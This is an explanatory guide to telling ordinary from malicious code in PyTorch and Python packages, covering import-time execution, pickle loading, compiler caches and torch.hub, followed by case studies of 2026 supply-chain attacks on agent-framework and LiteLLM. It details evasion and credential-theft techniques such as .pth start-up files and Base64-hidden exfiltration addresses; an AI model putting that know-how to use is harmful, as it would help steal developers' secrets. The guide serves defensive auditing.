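# How to tell ordinary code from malicious code when auditing PyTorch and other machine-learning frameworks

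## What runs when a framework is installed, imported and used

A machine-learning framework is a software library for building and training models. It provides tensors (multidimensional arrays of numbers), arithmetic on them, training code, and functions that save models to files and load them. PyTorch is one of the most widely used frameworks.

Auditing a framework, or a package or model file made for it, means reading and testing its code to decide whether it is safe to run. This is hard because a framework's normal behavior looks a lot like that of malware. It generates and runs code, calls compilers, loads binary libraries and reads model files that contain instructions. A search for dangerous function names finds matches throughout a legitimate copy of PyTorch. An auditor therefore has to know what code a framework runs, when it runs and who wrote it.

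Researchers like to work in Python, but Python is slow at heavy arithmetic, and its standard interpreter lets only one thread run Python code at a time. *PyTorch* (Paszke, Lerer and colleagues, 2019) describes a compromise in which the user writes ordinary Python and a compiled C++ library called libtorch does the tensor arithmetic. On a machine with a graphics processor (GPU), Python and C++ code on the main processor choose each operation and add it to a queue. The GPU then runs the operation as a kernel, a small program that reaches the hardware through CUDA, NVIDIA's system for GPU computing. An installed copy of PyTorch therefore contains both readable Python files and compiled files that an auditor can't read directly. Since version 2.11, PyTorch has installed CUDA 13 by default, but it still offers builds that run only on the main processor and contain fewer binaries to audit.

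PyTorch is also large, with about 1.28 million lines of Python and 0.9 million of C++ in version 2.6.0, according to the Debian page that carries its *Security Policy*. For *Unveiling Malicious Logic*, Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025) labelled the harmful statements in 370 malicious Python packages by hand. The packages averaged about 245 lines and took 75 to 120 minutes each. At that pace, one person would need more than 1,300 working days to go through PyTorch once, though this is a rough upper guess because labelling is slower than reading. The code also changes during that time. PyTorch's maintainers counted 2,995 commits from 487 contributors between versions 2.13 and 2.14, and they now aim for a release every two months.

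### From installation to import

Most people install Python packages with pip, which downloads them from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository. The code that runs during installation depends on the package's format.

If a package arrives as a source distribution, pip has to build it first. According to pip's *Build System Interface*, pip creates a temporary environment, installs the build tools that the package specifies, and calls those tools, which may compile C or C++ code. Older projects keep their build instructions in `setup.py`, a Python script that can contain any code. pip's documentation calls the build environment "isolated", but the isolation only keeps package versions separate. The script still runs with all the privileges of the user who ran pip.

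Python packages usually arrive as wheels, which are ready-built archives. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Binary distribution format* describes a wheel as a ZIP file with no `setup.py`. The installer unpacks it, checks each file against a list of hashes (short fingerprints of the contents) and moves the files into place, so none of the package's own code has to run during installation. The hashes show only that the files match the list in the wheel, and whoever builds a malicious wheel also writes that list.

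By default pip accepts both source distributions and wheels, and pip's *Secure installs* says that this "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". The option `--only-binary :all:` refuses source distributions, and `--require-hashes` refuses any file whose hash the user has not listed in advance. The first option blocks a route that attackers often use. Ryan and colleagues found 86% of their 2,962 signs of malice in `setup.py`. Of all these signs, 519 are metadata oddities, such as a suspicious author name, which hardly count as code that runs. Even if all 519 were in `setup.py`, excluding them would still leave the share at 83%.

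Code can next run when Python starts. Before running the user's program, the interpreter imports Python's *site* module, which searches the installation directory for files ending in `.pth`. Most lines in these files name a directory where Python should look for modules, but Python runs any line that begins with `import` as code, using `exec()`. This happens at every start, whether or not the program uses the package that installed the file. A wheel that ran no code during installation can therefore do so the next time anyone starts Python. System administrators and users can also write start-up modules, named `sitecustomize` and `usercustomize`.

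In *PEP 829*, Warsaw (2026) noted that recent attacks had used `.pth` files in this way and proposed a replacement, which Python 3.15 adopted. A package can now ship a `.start` file that names a function to call, and from version 3.18 Python will ignore the old `import` lines. In the discussion of *PEP 829*, Python's Steering Council, which decides on changes to the language, wanted the text to state that a malicious package can run code at start-up just as before. However, an auditor can look up a named function more easily than a string of code on one line.

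When the program reaches `import torch`, Python executes PyTorch's file `torch/__init__.py` from top to bottom. *Source code for torch*, a page in the documentation of a separate library called torchwrench, reproduces that file. On Linux, the file uses `ctypes`, Python's module for calling compiled code, to load a PyTorch library and, where necessary, more than a dozen NVIDIA libraries. It then imports PyTorch's compiled core. PyTorch's and NVIDIA's developers wrote nearly all of this code.

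The last lines of the file go through the installed packages, find each one that has registered a function under the name `torch.backends`, and call that function. Ji explains in *Autoloading Out-of-Tree Extension* that PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.5 so that makers of other processors, such as Intel's Gaudi or Huawei's Ascend, can plug in their own code. According to PyTorch's *Autoload Mechanism* (2025), the aim is for existing programs to work on new hardware without changes. The feature is sensible, but PyTorch does not check who registered the function, and the function does not appear in the user's program. An auditor could read all of PyTorch and still miss code that `import torch` runs on a particular machine. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_DEVICE_BACKEND_AUTOLOAD` to 0 turns the mechanism off.

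### From building a model to loading one

A PyTorch model is a Python program too. The user typically writes each layer as a class whose constructor creates the layer's parameters and whose `forward` method computes the output from the input. Both can also run any other Python code. This is a concern mainly when the class came with a model downloaded from a stranger, because building the model then runs the stranger's code. PyTorch's developers therefore recommend distributing a model's weights separately from its Python code.

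The user may then pass the model to `torch.compile` to make it faster. When the model first runs, PyTorch translates stretches of the Python code into optimized code, keeps the result, and translates again if later inputs break the assumptions behind it. By default it keeps up to eight versions of a given stretch, and if more are needed it runs the original code instead. The optimized code is generated by PyTorch's own compiler or by another one that the user names.

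Training repeats a loop in which the model makes predictions, PyTorch computes how to adjust the parameters, and an optimizer adjusts them. Code from other people usually runs alongside this loop. Paszke and colleagues let users decide how a dataset fetches its items, and many users call other packages to do it. PyTorch may also start extra processes to prepare data in parallel. Large training runs spread over several machines. PyTorch's distributed functions do not encrypt messages or check who sent them, and they execute the work they receive. Anyone who can reach the machine over the network can therefore run code with the privileges of the person training the model, as PyTorch's developers warn in their security policy.

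Finally, code can run when a program loads a model file, which can happen at any time after import. Serialization means writing an object in memory to a file, and deserialization means rebuilding it from the file. A checkpoint is a file that stores a model's weights and sometimes other training state. PyTorch checkpoints normally use pickle, Python's built-in serialization format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and whoever makes the file chooses those instructions. PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, has a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, that permits only certain functions and classes. The developers say never to load an untrusted checkpoint without this mode.

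### Ordinary, vulnerable or malicious

An auditor can classify a suspicious piece of code as ordinary, vulnerable or malicious. Ordinary code was written in good faith and works as intended. Vulnerable code was also written in good faith, but an attacker can misuse it. Malicious code was written to harm the user.

The library loading in `torch/__init__.py` is legitimate, although within a few lines it inspects its own process, loads binaries and suppresses errors. On Linux it opens `/proc/self/maps`, a system file that lists the memory regions of the running process and the libraries in them. Malware also reads this file, to locate code and data in a process's memory. PyTorch searches it only for the name of the CUDA runtime library and, if the name is there, loads the other NVIDIA libraries early. PyTorch's developers explain in a comment that Linux might otherwise load a wrong or outdated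 copy of one of them. If anything goes wrong, the code discards the error and continues. Ryan and colleagues list error suppression among their 47 signs of malice, and it was the most common, with 384 instances.

The restricted mode of `torch.load` is an example of vulnerable code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (January 2026) described a flaw in it, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity. A specially made checkpoint could corrupt the program's memory, and possibly run the attacker's code, even though the user had chosen the safer setting. The flaw in the loader was unintentional, and the harmful content was in the checkpoint file.

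For five days at the end of December 2022, people who installed the nightly (daily test) version of PyTorch on Linux with pip also received a compromised package called `torchtriton`, which ran a malicious binary. The binary was the payload, the part of an attack that does the harm, such as stealing passwords. PyTorch told these users to uninstall the package immediately. The stable version was unaffected.

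Some code is hard to classify as ordinary, vulnerable or malicious. One of GitLab's *PyTorch* advisories concerned PyTorch's remote-call system, which rebuilds objects from network messages without a security check. The advisory was withdrawn because this is known functionality. PyTorch's developers say openly that these functions are for internal networks, and they do not accept reports about them as vulnerabilities. That seems fair as a judgement on PyTorch, but a company that had left such a machine open to the internet would still be at risk, so an auditor has to judge the installation as well as the code. The difference between vulnerable and malicious code depends on intent, which the code does not always reveal, because someone can plant a bug on purpose.

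### Five questions for the auditor

The same function call can belong to any of the three verdicts, so the auditor has to examine its context. Five questions cover most of what the auditor needs to know. The table applies them to PyTorch's library loading and to `10Cent10`, a package in the collection of Ryan and colleagues. During installation, its `setup.py` opened a connection to a remote address and gave whoever was at the other end a command shell.

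| Question | PyTorch's library loading | `10Cent10` |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the code? | `import torch` | `pip install` |
| Who controls its input? | Anyone who can write to the directories where Python looks for modules | The attacker, who types the commands |
| What can it reach? | Everything the user's account can; it uses one system file and some libraries | Everything the user's account can, through the shell |
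| Does the stated function need it? | Yes: GPU arithmetic needs these libraries | No: installing a package takes no remote shell |
| Does it match the published source? | The auditor can compare it with PyTorch's public repository | A match would prove nothing, since the published package is itself harmful |

Ordinary code differs from vulnerable code in what someone can gain by controlling its input. Someone who can write to Python's module directories could make PyTorch load a fake NVIDIA library, but they could also replace PyTorch's own Python files, so the library loading gives an attacker no new power. The flawed checkpoint loader, by contrast, might let a stranger who could only send a file gain control of the machine.

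The question of what the code can reach covers files, credentials, the network and other processes. Python does not isolate parts of a program from each other, so in principle the code can nearly always reach whatever the user can, and the auditor learns more from what it actually accesses. Whether the stated function needs this access is the hardest of the five questions, and answering it takes some knowledge of how frameworks work. For example, a package that resizes images does not need to read saved passwords, but it is less obvious whether it needs to start a compiler.

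### How often a check is wrong

Auditors rarely ask these questions about every file by hand. They use scanners to choose which files to examine closely. A scanner's false-positive rate is the share of benign items it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of malicious items it misses.

Suppose a company scans 10,010 model files, 10 of them malicious, with a scanner that has a 2% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate. (The numbers are invented.) The scanner flags 9 of the 10 malicious files and 200 of the 10,000 benign ones. Staff then have 209 alarms to investigate, of which only 9, about 4%, are real.

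Suppose the scanner's makers had tested it on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files. At the same two rates, it would have raised 4,500 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so 98% of its alarms would have been right. This percentage differs from the earlier one because malicious files are more common in this test. Someone who reads only the test result will be unprepared for the 200 false alarms.

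## Ordinary framework code that looks suspicious

PyTorch runs strings as code, rewrites functions in memory, starts compilers and downloads third-party software. To tell these ordinary actions from an attack, an auditor mostly has to trace where the input to each one comes from.

### Python source that torch.fx writes and runs

Python's built-in `exec` function runs text as code. Malware authors like it because they can keep the text scrambled until just before it runs, so many scanners flag it. PyTorch calls `exec` in torch.fx, a toolkit for changing models automatically, for instance by replacing one operation with another throughout a model.

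PyTorch's *torch.fx* (2020) describes how the toolkit works. A tracer runs the model on stand-in values called proxies and records every operation on them. The record is a graph, an ordered list of nodes that stand for inputs, function calls and the output. A developer can edit the graph, and torch.fx then turns it back into Python source. Here is a function with two operations, an addition and a "relu", which replaces negative numbers with zero:

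```python
import torch, torch.fx

def add_then_relu(a, b):
    return torch.relu(a + b)

traced = torch.fx.symbolic_trace(add_then_relu)
print(traced.code)
```

The graph has five nodes: the inputs `a` and `b`, a call to `operator.add`, a call to `torch.relu`, and the output. The last line of the example prints the source that torch.fx generates from them:

```python
def forward(self, a, b):
    add = a + b;  a = b = None
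    relu = torch.relu(add);  add = None
    return relu
```

The assignments to `None` only let Python free memory it no longer needs. An auditor can follow this text to the `exec` call in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.fx.graph_module*, here in version 2.5:

1. `symbolic_trace` passes the graph to the constructor of a class called `GraphModule`, which assigns it to the attribute `graph`.
2. The assignment triggers a short method that checks that the value really is a graph and then calls `recompile()`.
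3. `recompile()` asks the graph for its Python source and stores the text as `_code`, which is what `traced.code` returns.
4. `recompile()` hands the same text to `_forward_from_src`, along with a dictionary of the objects that the code may refer to, such as `torch`. Two more small functions pass it on.
5. The last of them, `_exec_with_source`, runs `exec(compile(src, key, "exec"), globals)`. PyTorch takes the new function `forward` out of the dictionary and attaches it to the module's class.

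Later versions work the same way but pass one more argument to `compile`. The `exec` call only defines `forward`. The addition happens later, when someone calls `traced` with real tensors.

The variable `key` holds a made-up file name such as `<eval_with_key>.0`. PyTorch stores the generated source under that name so that error messages can show the faulty line. Someone hiding a payload would usually not want its source to appear in error messages.

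The auditor can also test the link between graph and text by changing the graph:

```python
import operator

for node in traced.graph.nodes:
    if node.target is operator.add:
        node.target = operator.mul
traced.recompile()
```

The second line of `traced.code` now begins `add = a * b`. The node kept its old name, but its operation changed with the graph. Without the call to `recompile()`, `traced.code` would still contain the old text.

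This shows where the string came from but not whether it is harmless. A node can call any Python function, including one that deletes files, so the auditor should read the list of functions the nodes call. In a normal model these are tensor operations, layers and a little arithmetic.

The generated code can also look clean when the original function contains malicious code, because tracing runs the function once and records only operations on proxies. If `add_then_relu` contained `print("hello")`, Python would print the greeting during tracing, but the generated source would not include the call. A payload in the same place would behave the same way, so the auditor has to read the original function as well. `traced.code` returns stored text, so it would not show whether a program had replaced `forward` afterwards. Disassembling the method with Python's `dis` module would reveal the swap.

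Some differences between the original and the generated code are innocent. A model might call `dropout`, which randomly zeroes some values during training, and pass it a setting that records whether training is under way. The tracer can freeze that setting at `True`. In PyTorch's example, the traced model keeps zeroing values after the user switches training off, and all 15 numbers in its output differ from the expected ones. The tracer can also freeze a single random number into the code. An auditor who compared only the results might suspect tampering.

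The same `exec` call becomes risky when the text comes from a file. When a program pickles a `GraphModule`, PyTorch saves the generated source but not the graph, because the graph format may change between versions. To rebuild the object, `reduce_graph_module` reads the source from the file, adds import statements at the top, and runs it through the same `exec` call. PyTorch has no graph to compare the source with, so it runs whatever is in the file before tracing the result to make a new graph. An auditor can demonstrate this harmlessly with a test file whose saved source contains an extra `print` line.

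An attacker can put malicious code in a saved `GraphModule` without changing torch.fx. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, `torch.load` has used its restricted mode by default since version 2.6. Loading a saved `GraphModule` requires more than this mode permits, and a request to turn the mode off to load one is a reason to ask who made the file.

A related method, `to_folder`, writes a traced model to disk as a Python file called `module.py`. It can describe linear, convolution and batch-normalization layers in one line of code each. It saves other parts of the model as pickle files, and writes a `torch.load` call into `module.py` that switches the restricted mode off. If that line appears in a repository, it is probably just generated code, though it might well look malicious. The pickle files beside it still need the same care as any others.

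### Functions that TorchDynamo rewrites in memory

TorchDynamo is the part of `torch.compile` that captures the user's Python code. According to PyTorch's detailed guide to Dynamo, it relies on a hook that Python 3.6 introduced with PEP 523, a proposal meant to let outside developers build just-in-time compilers. These compilers translate code shortly before it runs.

Python normally compiles a function into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that its interpreter runs. With the hook in place, Dynamo receives a function's bytecode and arguments just before the interpreter would run it. Dynamo gathers the tensor operations into a torch.fx graph, passes the graph to a compiler, and produces new bytecode that calls the compiled result. The source file on disk stays the same, so comparing files would not reveal the change.

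PyTorch's *Dynamo Overview* (2025) works through a small function that computes `x` from the input `a`, flips the sign of `b` if the sum of `b` is negative, and returns `x * b`. Dynamo can't put all of this in one graph because the choice of branch depends on the value of the sum. The rewritten function first calls a generated function, `__compiled_fn_0`, which does the arithmetic before the branch and returns `x` and the result of the comparison. Depending on that result, it then calls either `__resume_at_30_1`, which flips the sign of `b` and multiplies, or `__resume_at_38_2`, which only multiplies. The numbers 30 and 38 are the positions in the original bytecode from which these two functions continue.

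The functions Dynamo generates look like injected code to someone who hasn't seen its output before, because the user didn't write them and Dynamo adds them to the global namespace of the user's module. An auditor can easily check their purpose by comparing them with the original function.

Dynamo generates another function, called a guard, to check that later inputs meet its assumptions. In the example, the guard requires, among other things, that both inputs be tensors of ten 32-bit numbers on the CPU. A burst of new code in the middle of a long run may only mean that the last batch of data was shorter than the others and failed the guard.

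An auditor can see all of this by setting the environment variable `TORCH_LOGS` to `"+dynamo,guards,bytecode"`, which prints the old and new bytecode together. The depyf package turns the bytecode back into readable Python, but it installs its own hooks, so it is best run on a test machine.

A malicious hook would differ from PyTorch's in when it is active and what it adds. An older version of PyTorch installs its hook when it enters a compiled region and restores the previous one when it leaves. A package that installs a hook on import, when nobody has called `torch.compile`, needs an explanation. So does new bytecode that opens a file or network connection that the original function did not. The hook can see the arguments of the functions it handles, so a malicious one could collect passwords. Some debuggers and other compilers use the same mechanism legitimately, but an image-resizing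 package has no obvious use for it.

Installing such a hook takes compiled code, so the auditor can search a package's binaries for `InterpreterState_SetEvalFrameFunc`, which is part of the name of the Python function that installs it. A package could still use a hook even if the search finds nothing, because a binary can disguise the name it uses to look up the function, and a Python program can use PyTorch's own hook.

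The user can also choose the compiler, or backend, that receives the graph. In PyTorch's example, the backend is a short Python function that prints the graph and returns the graph's own `forward` method. Dynamo also passes sample inputs to the backend, then calls whatever function the backend returns. A malicious backend could copy the data or change the arithmetic while Dynamo worked as intended, so the source code of the backend named in `torch.compile(backend=...)` is worth reading.

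### Compilers that start while a program runs

The usual backend, TorchInductor, turns the graph into C++ for the CPU or into Triton, a Python-like language for GPU kernels (University of Washington PLSE, *How does torch.compile work?*, 2025). For C++, Inductor writes the source to disk, starts a compiler such as `g++`, and loads the resulting shared library into the running program. Triton has its own compiler, which on NVIDIA hardware also starts an assembler called `ptxas`.

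Security software may reasonably flag Inductor because it writes source code to a temporary directory, compiles it and loads the result. Attackers sometimes do the same, since scanners are better at recognizing finished binaries than source text. Inductor should generate code when a compiled model first runs or when its inputs fail the guards. Setting `TORCH_LOGS` to `"output_code"` prints the generated source, which should contain loops over arrays, arithmetic and calls into PyTorch. A network address or a command to start another program would be hard to explain there, although the Python file that Inductor writes alongside the kernels contains ordinary code for compiling them.

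A fixed list of permitted compilers will go out of date. PyTorch 2.13 gave Inductor a second way to generate fast GPU code, using a kernel language called CuTeDSL. Version 2.14 extended the use of CuTeDSL to matrix multiplication (PyTorch, 2026). An unfamiliar compiler process that appears after an upgrade may be a new part of PyTorch, and the release notes are the first place to check.

Compilation is slow, so Inductor caches generated source, compiled libraries and pickled records of earlier compilations. On Linux the cache is normally in `/tmp/torchinductor_<username>`, but the environment variable `TORCHINDUCTOR_CACHE_DIR` can move it. Later runs can load the cached files without compiling anything, so someone who can write to the cache may be able to run code in the user's program that an auditor would not find by reading the model and the PyTorch source.

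In their security policy, PyTorch's developers warn that someone could corrupt the compiler cache their test builds share. They do not let anyone publish binaries from those builds for general use, and they compile every official release from scratch on a fresh machine. A company could apply the same caution to Inductor. The auditor should check who owns the cache directory and who can write to it, especially on a shared computer or where several machines use one cache. If a file in the cache looks wrong, the auditor can rerun the program with an empty cache directory to see whether Inductor produces the same file again.

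PyTorch also lets other developers compile their own C++ and CUDA extensions through the module `torch.utils.cpp_extension`, usually to add an operation that PyTorch lacks or speed up an existing one. A package can use the module in `setup.py` to compile code during installation. A program can also call `load` with a list of source files, or `load_inline` with the C++ source as a string. PyTorch then writes instructions for the build tool Ninja, runs it, and imports the finished library. By default, it stores the files in a cache directory in the user's account.

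An auditor can check whether Inductor's C++ follows from a graph of tensor operations, but an extension can contain anything its outside author chooses to write. The fact that PyTorch helps build the extension isn't evidence that the author meant well, so the auditor has to read the C++ and CUDA files and the compiler options. Code that downloads the source just before compiling it, or assembles it from scrambled strings, deserves close attention, as does a compiler option that links in a prebuilt library that has no source code.

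Fewer users may need to compile extensions in future, because PyTorch 2.8 introduced a limited stable interface that should let one extension binary work with several versions of PyTorch. As a result, auditors will probably receive finished binaries more often and have to ask for the source and a way to rebuild them.

### Libraries and plug-ins that load with PyTorch

Loading a shared library can run code before the program calls any of the library's functions, because a C++ library may contain initializers that the operating system runs on loading. PyTorch's own libraries use initializers to register their operations. An attacker can use them to start a payload, so an auditor should not assume that a library is inactive because no Python code seems to call it.

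`import torch` normally loads PyTorch's own libraries, those of NVIDIA or another hardware maker, and the system libraries that these depend on. PyTorch's libraries should be in the `lib` directory of the installed `torch` package, and NVIDIA's should be in NVIDIA's packages or the system's CUDA installation. On Linux, the auditor can import PyTorch in a clean environment, list the libraries loaded in the process, and compare the list with one from the machine in question. This would reveal a library loaded from a download folder or another user's directory, but to catch a changed library with the right name, the auditor has to compare the files themselves.

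Other packages also load libraries for PyTorch. In *Automatic out-of-tree backend loading*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a developer describes adding support for OpenCL, a programming system for GPUs and other processors. The program calls `torch.ops.load_library("build/libpt_ocl.so")`, and the developer asks whether PyTorch could load the file automatically. The purpose is legitimate, but the path is relative, so the file that loads depends on the directory where the user starts the program. Someone who could place a `build` folder in that directory could substitute another library. An absolute path inside the installed package would be safer and easier to audit.

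PyTorch now offers roughly what this developer wanted, through its `torch.backends` registrations. In Ji's example, a package called `torch_foo` registers by adding the line `torch_foo = torch_foo:_autoload` to its installation settings. PyTorch then imports the module `torch_foo` and calls its function `_autoload`, so code can run at either step.

The registered function may be empty. In PyTorch's own tutorial for hardware makers, the `_autoload` function contains only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. The plug-in still works because importing the module has already run its top-level code. An auditor who read only the registered function would miss that code.

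The real plug-ins also contain some odd-looking code, which Ji says is there to prevent circular imports. Intel's package for its Gaudi processors keeps a flag to record whether it has already loaded, and returns early if so. Huawei's package for its Ascend processors sets `TORCH_DEVICE_BACKEND_AUTOLOAD` to 0 before it imports PyTorch. This might look like an attempt to avoid detection, because it switches off a loading mechanism from inside the program.

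The auditor can list the registrations before importing PyTorch:

```python
from importlib.metadata import entry_points

for item in entry_points(group="torch.backends"):
    print(item.name, item.value)
```

This reads the packages' metadata without importing the plug-ins. On a machine with only NVIDIA hardware, the list will often be empty. A plug-in for a processor the machine lacks may be left over from an earlier setup, but a package that has nothing to do with hardware should not be on the list.

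### Repositories that torch.hub downloads

With torch.hub, a user can fetch a published model in one line, such as `torch.hub.load("pytorch/vision", "resnet50")`. The first argument names a GitHub repository, and the second names a function. PyTorch downloads the repository, imports its `hubconf.py`, calls the function and returns the result, usually a model. During the import, PyTorch puts the repository's folder at the front of Python's module search path. Python can therefore import a file from the repository instead of an installed module of the same name, if the program has not already imported that module.

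`torch.hub.load` downloads code and runs it immediately, much as a malware dropper does. In *torch.hub security improvement*, PyTorch's developers acknowledged that the function assumed the user trusted the repository, and they added a setting called `trust_repo`. At first the default only produced a warning. According to PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025), the default is now `"check"`, which asks the user for permission unless the repository is already on a trusted list.

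The user approves a repository, but its owner can change the code the next day. PyTorch's rules for publishers require a branch or a tag (a named version), and an owner can move either to new code. PyTorch also skips the permission prompt for a few owners it trusts by default, including `pytorch` and `facebookresearch`. A script can skip the prompt for any repository with `trust_repo=True`. That setting is not suspicious in itself, since nobody is there to answer the prompt during an overnight job, but it lets the script's author decide instead of the user.

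Another setting, `skip_validation`, turns off a check that the requested branch or commit (a saved state of the code) belongs to the repository's owner. GitHub can show a commit from somebody else's copy of a project under the original project's address, so a script that sets `skip_validation=True` and asks for an unfamiliar commit deserves a closer look. The script's author may only have wanted to avoid a request to GitHub that kept failing.

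PyTorch keeps downloaded repositories in `~/.cache/torch/hub` by default and reuses the saved copy unless the user sets `force_reload=True`. So two people can run the same line on the same day and execute different code. The auditor should examine the copy on the machine, not just the current version on GitHub, and record which commit it matches.

Code in `hubconf.py` often calls `torch.hub.load_state_dict_from_url`, which downloads a checkpoint and loads it. This function's `weights_only` setting still defaults to `False`, although `torch.load` now defaults to `True`. A user who has heard that PyTorch now loads files in restricted mode could easily assume that this function does too. According to PyTorch, setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 imposes restricted mode on every call to `torch.load`, which helps when the auditor can't edit the script. This protects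 only against a malicious checkpoint, because `hubconf.py` has already run by the time the checkpoint loads.

The function can compare the file with a hash in its name, but only if the caller requests it. The name need contain only the first eight hexadecimal digits of the hash, as in `resnet18-5c106cde.pth`. Eight digits are enough to catch a damaged download, but a determined attacker can keep making small changes to a malicious file until its hash starts with the same digits, which takes about 4.3 billion (16⁸) attempts on average. Checking all 64 digits prevents this, provided the auditor gets the hash from somewhere other than the server that supplied the file.

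A malicious use of `torch.hub` may look exactly like a normal one apart from the repository's name. The PyTorch code that fetches the repository would be genuine, and the payload would be in `hubconf.py` or a file it imports. It is safest to download the repository without importing it, read it, and then load that copy with `source="local"`.

### Pickled objects that travel between processes

PyTorch can start extra processes to prepare training data. These processes exchange objects with the main program through Python's `multiprocessing` module, which uses pickle. PyTorch usually puts a tensor's numbers in shared memory and pickles only a short description of where to find them. In a monitoring tool, this looks like a program that starts copies of itself, shares memory with them and unpickles what they send.

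A pickle can call functions as it loads, so its safety depends mainly on who can write to the channel that carries it. On a single machine, the parent process normally creates a private connection to its workers. An attacker who could write to that connection would generally already control the user's account, and so would gain little. Python 3.14 changed how Linux programs start workers by default, and the parent now pickles more of what it sends them, so an increase in pickling after upgrading to that version is not suspicious.

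Training across several machines is different because the messages cross a network. PyTorch's distributed functions share tensors as plain numbers where they can, but those that send arbitrary Python objects or call functions on other machines use pickle. Three components named in PyTorch's security policy lack identity checks: c10d, which handles communication between processes; RPC, which calls functions remotely; and TCPStore, a small server that lets the machines find each other. Omitting these checks for speed is sensible on a closed network, but on an open one an attack can succeed without any change to PyTorch's code.

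The auditor should therefore check which ports the job opens, which machines can reach them, and whether every address in the settings belongs to the training cluster. If a job meant to use one GPU connects to an outside machine, the auditor should find out why. If a port is open to the internet, the company should close it before the audit continues.

### What to expect and what to investigate

| Pattern | Normal purpose | Expected trigger and input | Finding that calls for investigation |
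|---|---|---|---|
| `exec` in torch.fx | Turn an edited graph back into a Python function | Tracing or `recompile()`; text from a graph of tensor operations | The text comes from an untrusted file, or a node calls a function that reaches files or the network |
| A hook that rewrites bytecode | Let TorchDynamo capture tensor operations | First run under `torch.compile`, or inputs that fail a guard | A package installs the hook without `torch.compile`, or the new code does something the original did not |
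| TorchInductor starts a compiler or loads a cached result | Make a model faster | A run of a compiled model; source from its graph, or a cache that only the user can write to | The source contains network addresses or unrelated commands, or others can write to the cache |
| `cpp_extension` builds a library | Add an operation that PyTorch lacks | Installation, or a call to `load` or `load_inline`; readable C++ or CUDA source | The program downloads or unscrambles the source first, or links in a binary of unknown origin |
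| Shared libraries load during import | Provide tensor arithmetic and access to the GPU | `import torch`; files from PyTorch, the hardware maker or the system | A library comes from an unexpected directory or differs from the published file |
| A package registers under `torch.backends` | Support another maker's processor | `import torch`; a plug-in for hardware the machine uses | The package has nothing to do with hardware, or its top-level code does unrelated work |
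| torch.hub imports a repository | Fetch a published model | `torch.hub.load`; a repository the user chose and someone has read | The script names an unfamiliar repository and turns off the checks, or the saved copy differs from the reviewed one |
| Processes exchange pickled objects | Share data and work | Data loading or distributed training; messages from the job's own processes | Outsiders can reach the port, or the job connects to a machine outside the cluster |

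## How malicious code in Python packages runs and hides

In 2026 attackers put malware into several popular Python packages for AI work. The malware used ordinary Python features to start running and ordinary libraries to send out the stolen data, so many of its individual lines look no more suspicious than the PyTorch code that runs strings as code or starts compilers.

### Microsoft's agent-framework

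Microsoft publishes agent-framework, a package for building AI agents, on PyPI. The last clean version before the attack was 1.26.0. On November 17, 2026, at 20:35 UTC, an attacker uploaded version 1.26.1, and version 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later. Both were removed from PyPI at about 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026).

Both versions installed a `.pth` start-up file, so the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used agent-framework. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026), the file in version 1.26.2 was 23 bytes long and contained one line:

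```python
import af_runtime_diag
```

A scanner searching this line for dangerous function names would find none. The malware was in the module that the line imports. That module ended by calling `_start()`, which set the environment variable `_AF_TEL` to 1 so that the malware would not start again in child processes. It then forked the process to do the stealing in the background, or used a background thread if forking failed. The code suppressed its own errors, so the user would probably have noticed nothing.

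Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often contain passwords. The malware copied every variable whose name included a word such as TOKEN, SECRET or KEY. It also read up to 80 files where developer tools store logins, including those of Git, Docker, pip and Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. On Linux, it searched the variables of up to 300 other processes through the system directory `/proc`, so it could also steal passwords from programs unrelated to Python.

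The malware also requested new credentials. Build services such as GitHub Actions can give a running job a short-lived token that proves its identity, so nobody has to store a cloud password. Version 1.26.2 requested these tokens from GitHub Actions, and both versions requested them from Azure DevOps, Microsoft's build service. On machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, the malware requested tokens for 12 services by Read's count, including Key Vault, where companies store passwords. Attackers could therefore have gained access to a company's cloud account even if it stored no passwords on its build machines.

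The malware packed everything into one compressed message and sent it to webhook.site, a public service that developers use to inspect test messages. In the source code, the full address appeared only in Base64, an encoding that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols. Base64 is not encryption, and anyone can reverse it. Here is the same technique with a harmless address:

```python
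import base64
print(base64.b64decode("aHR0cHM6Ly9leGFtcGxlLmNvbQ==").decode())
```

This prints `https://example.com`. A search for `http` would miss the encoded address, but the Base64 encoding of any text that starts with `http` begins with `aHR0c`, so an auditor can search for that too. Searching for `aHR0c` would miss an address disguised in some other way.

The attacker used a free webhook.site address, which limited the damage. These addresses accept at most 100 messages, and Read reports that this one captured no more than 50. The package normally gets about 41,000 downloads a week, but OpenSourceMalware warns against treating download figures as a count of victims.

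In version 1.26.1, the `.pth` file imported one of the package's own modules, which started a stealer in `_telemetry.py`. For version 1.26.2, the attacker restored the imported module to its clean version and moved the stealer to new files. Anyone who searched only for the file names from 1.26.1 would have missed 1.26.2. The file names in both versions suggest diagnostics or usage statistics, which many legitimate packages collect.

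As of November 22, Microsoft had not explained how the attacker gained access, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked*. OpenSourceMalware thinks the attacker controlled a publishing account, because version 1.26.2 came out after PyPI had quarantined 1.26.1. Microsoft's public repository has no release numbered 1.26.1, so the attacker may have uploaded the files directly to PyPI.

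### Two attacks on LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets programs call more than 100 language models in the same way, so the machines that run it tend to hold valuable API keys, which are passwords for programs. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it. The malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8, published 13 minutes later, added a `.pth` file, according to Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*.

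That file was 34,628 bytes long because it contained the malware itself. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its opening, which starts a second Python process to decode a long Base64 string and run the result with `exec`. The start of the string decodes to two ordinary lines, `import subprocess` and `import tempfile`.

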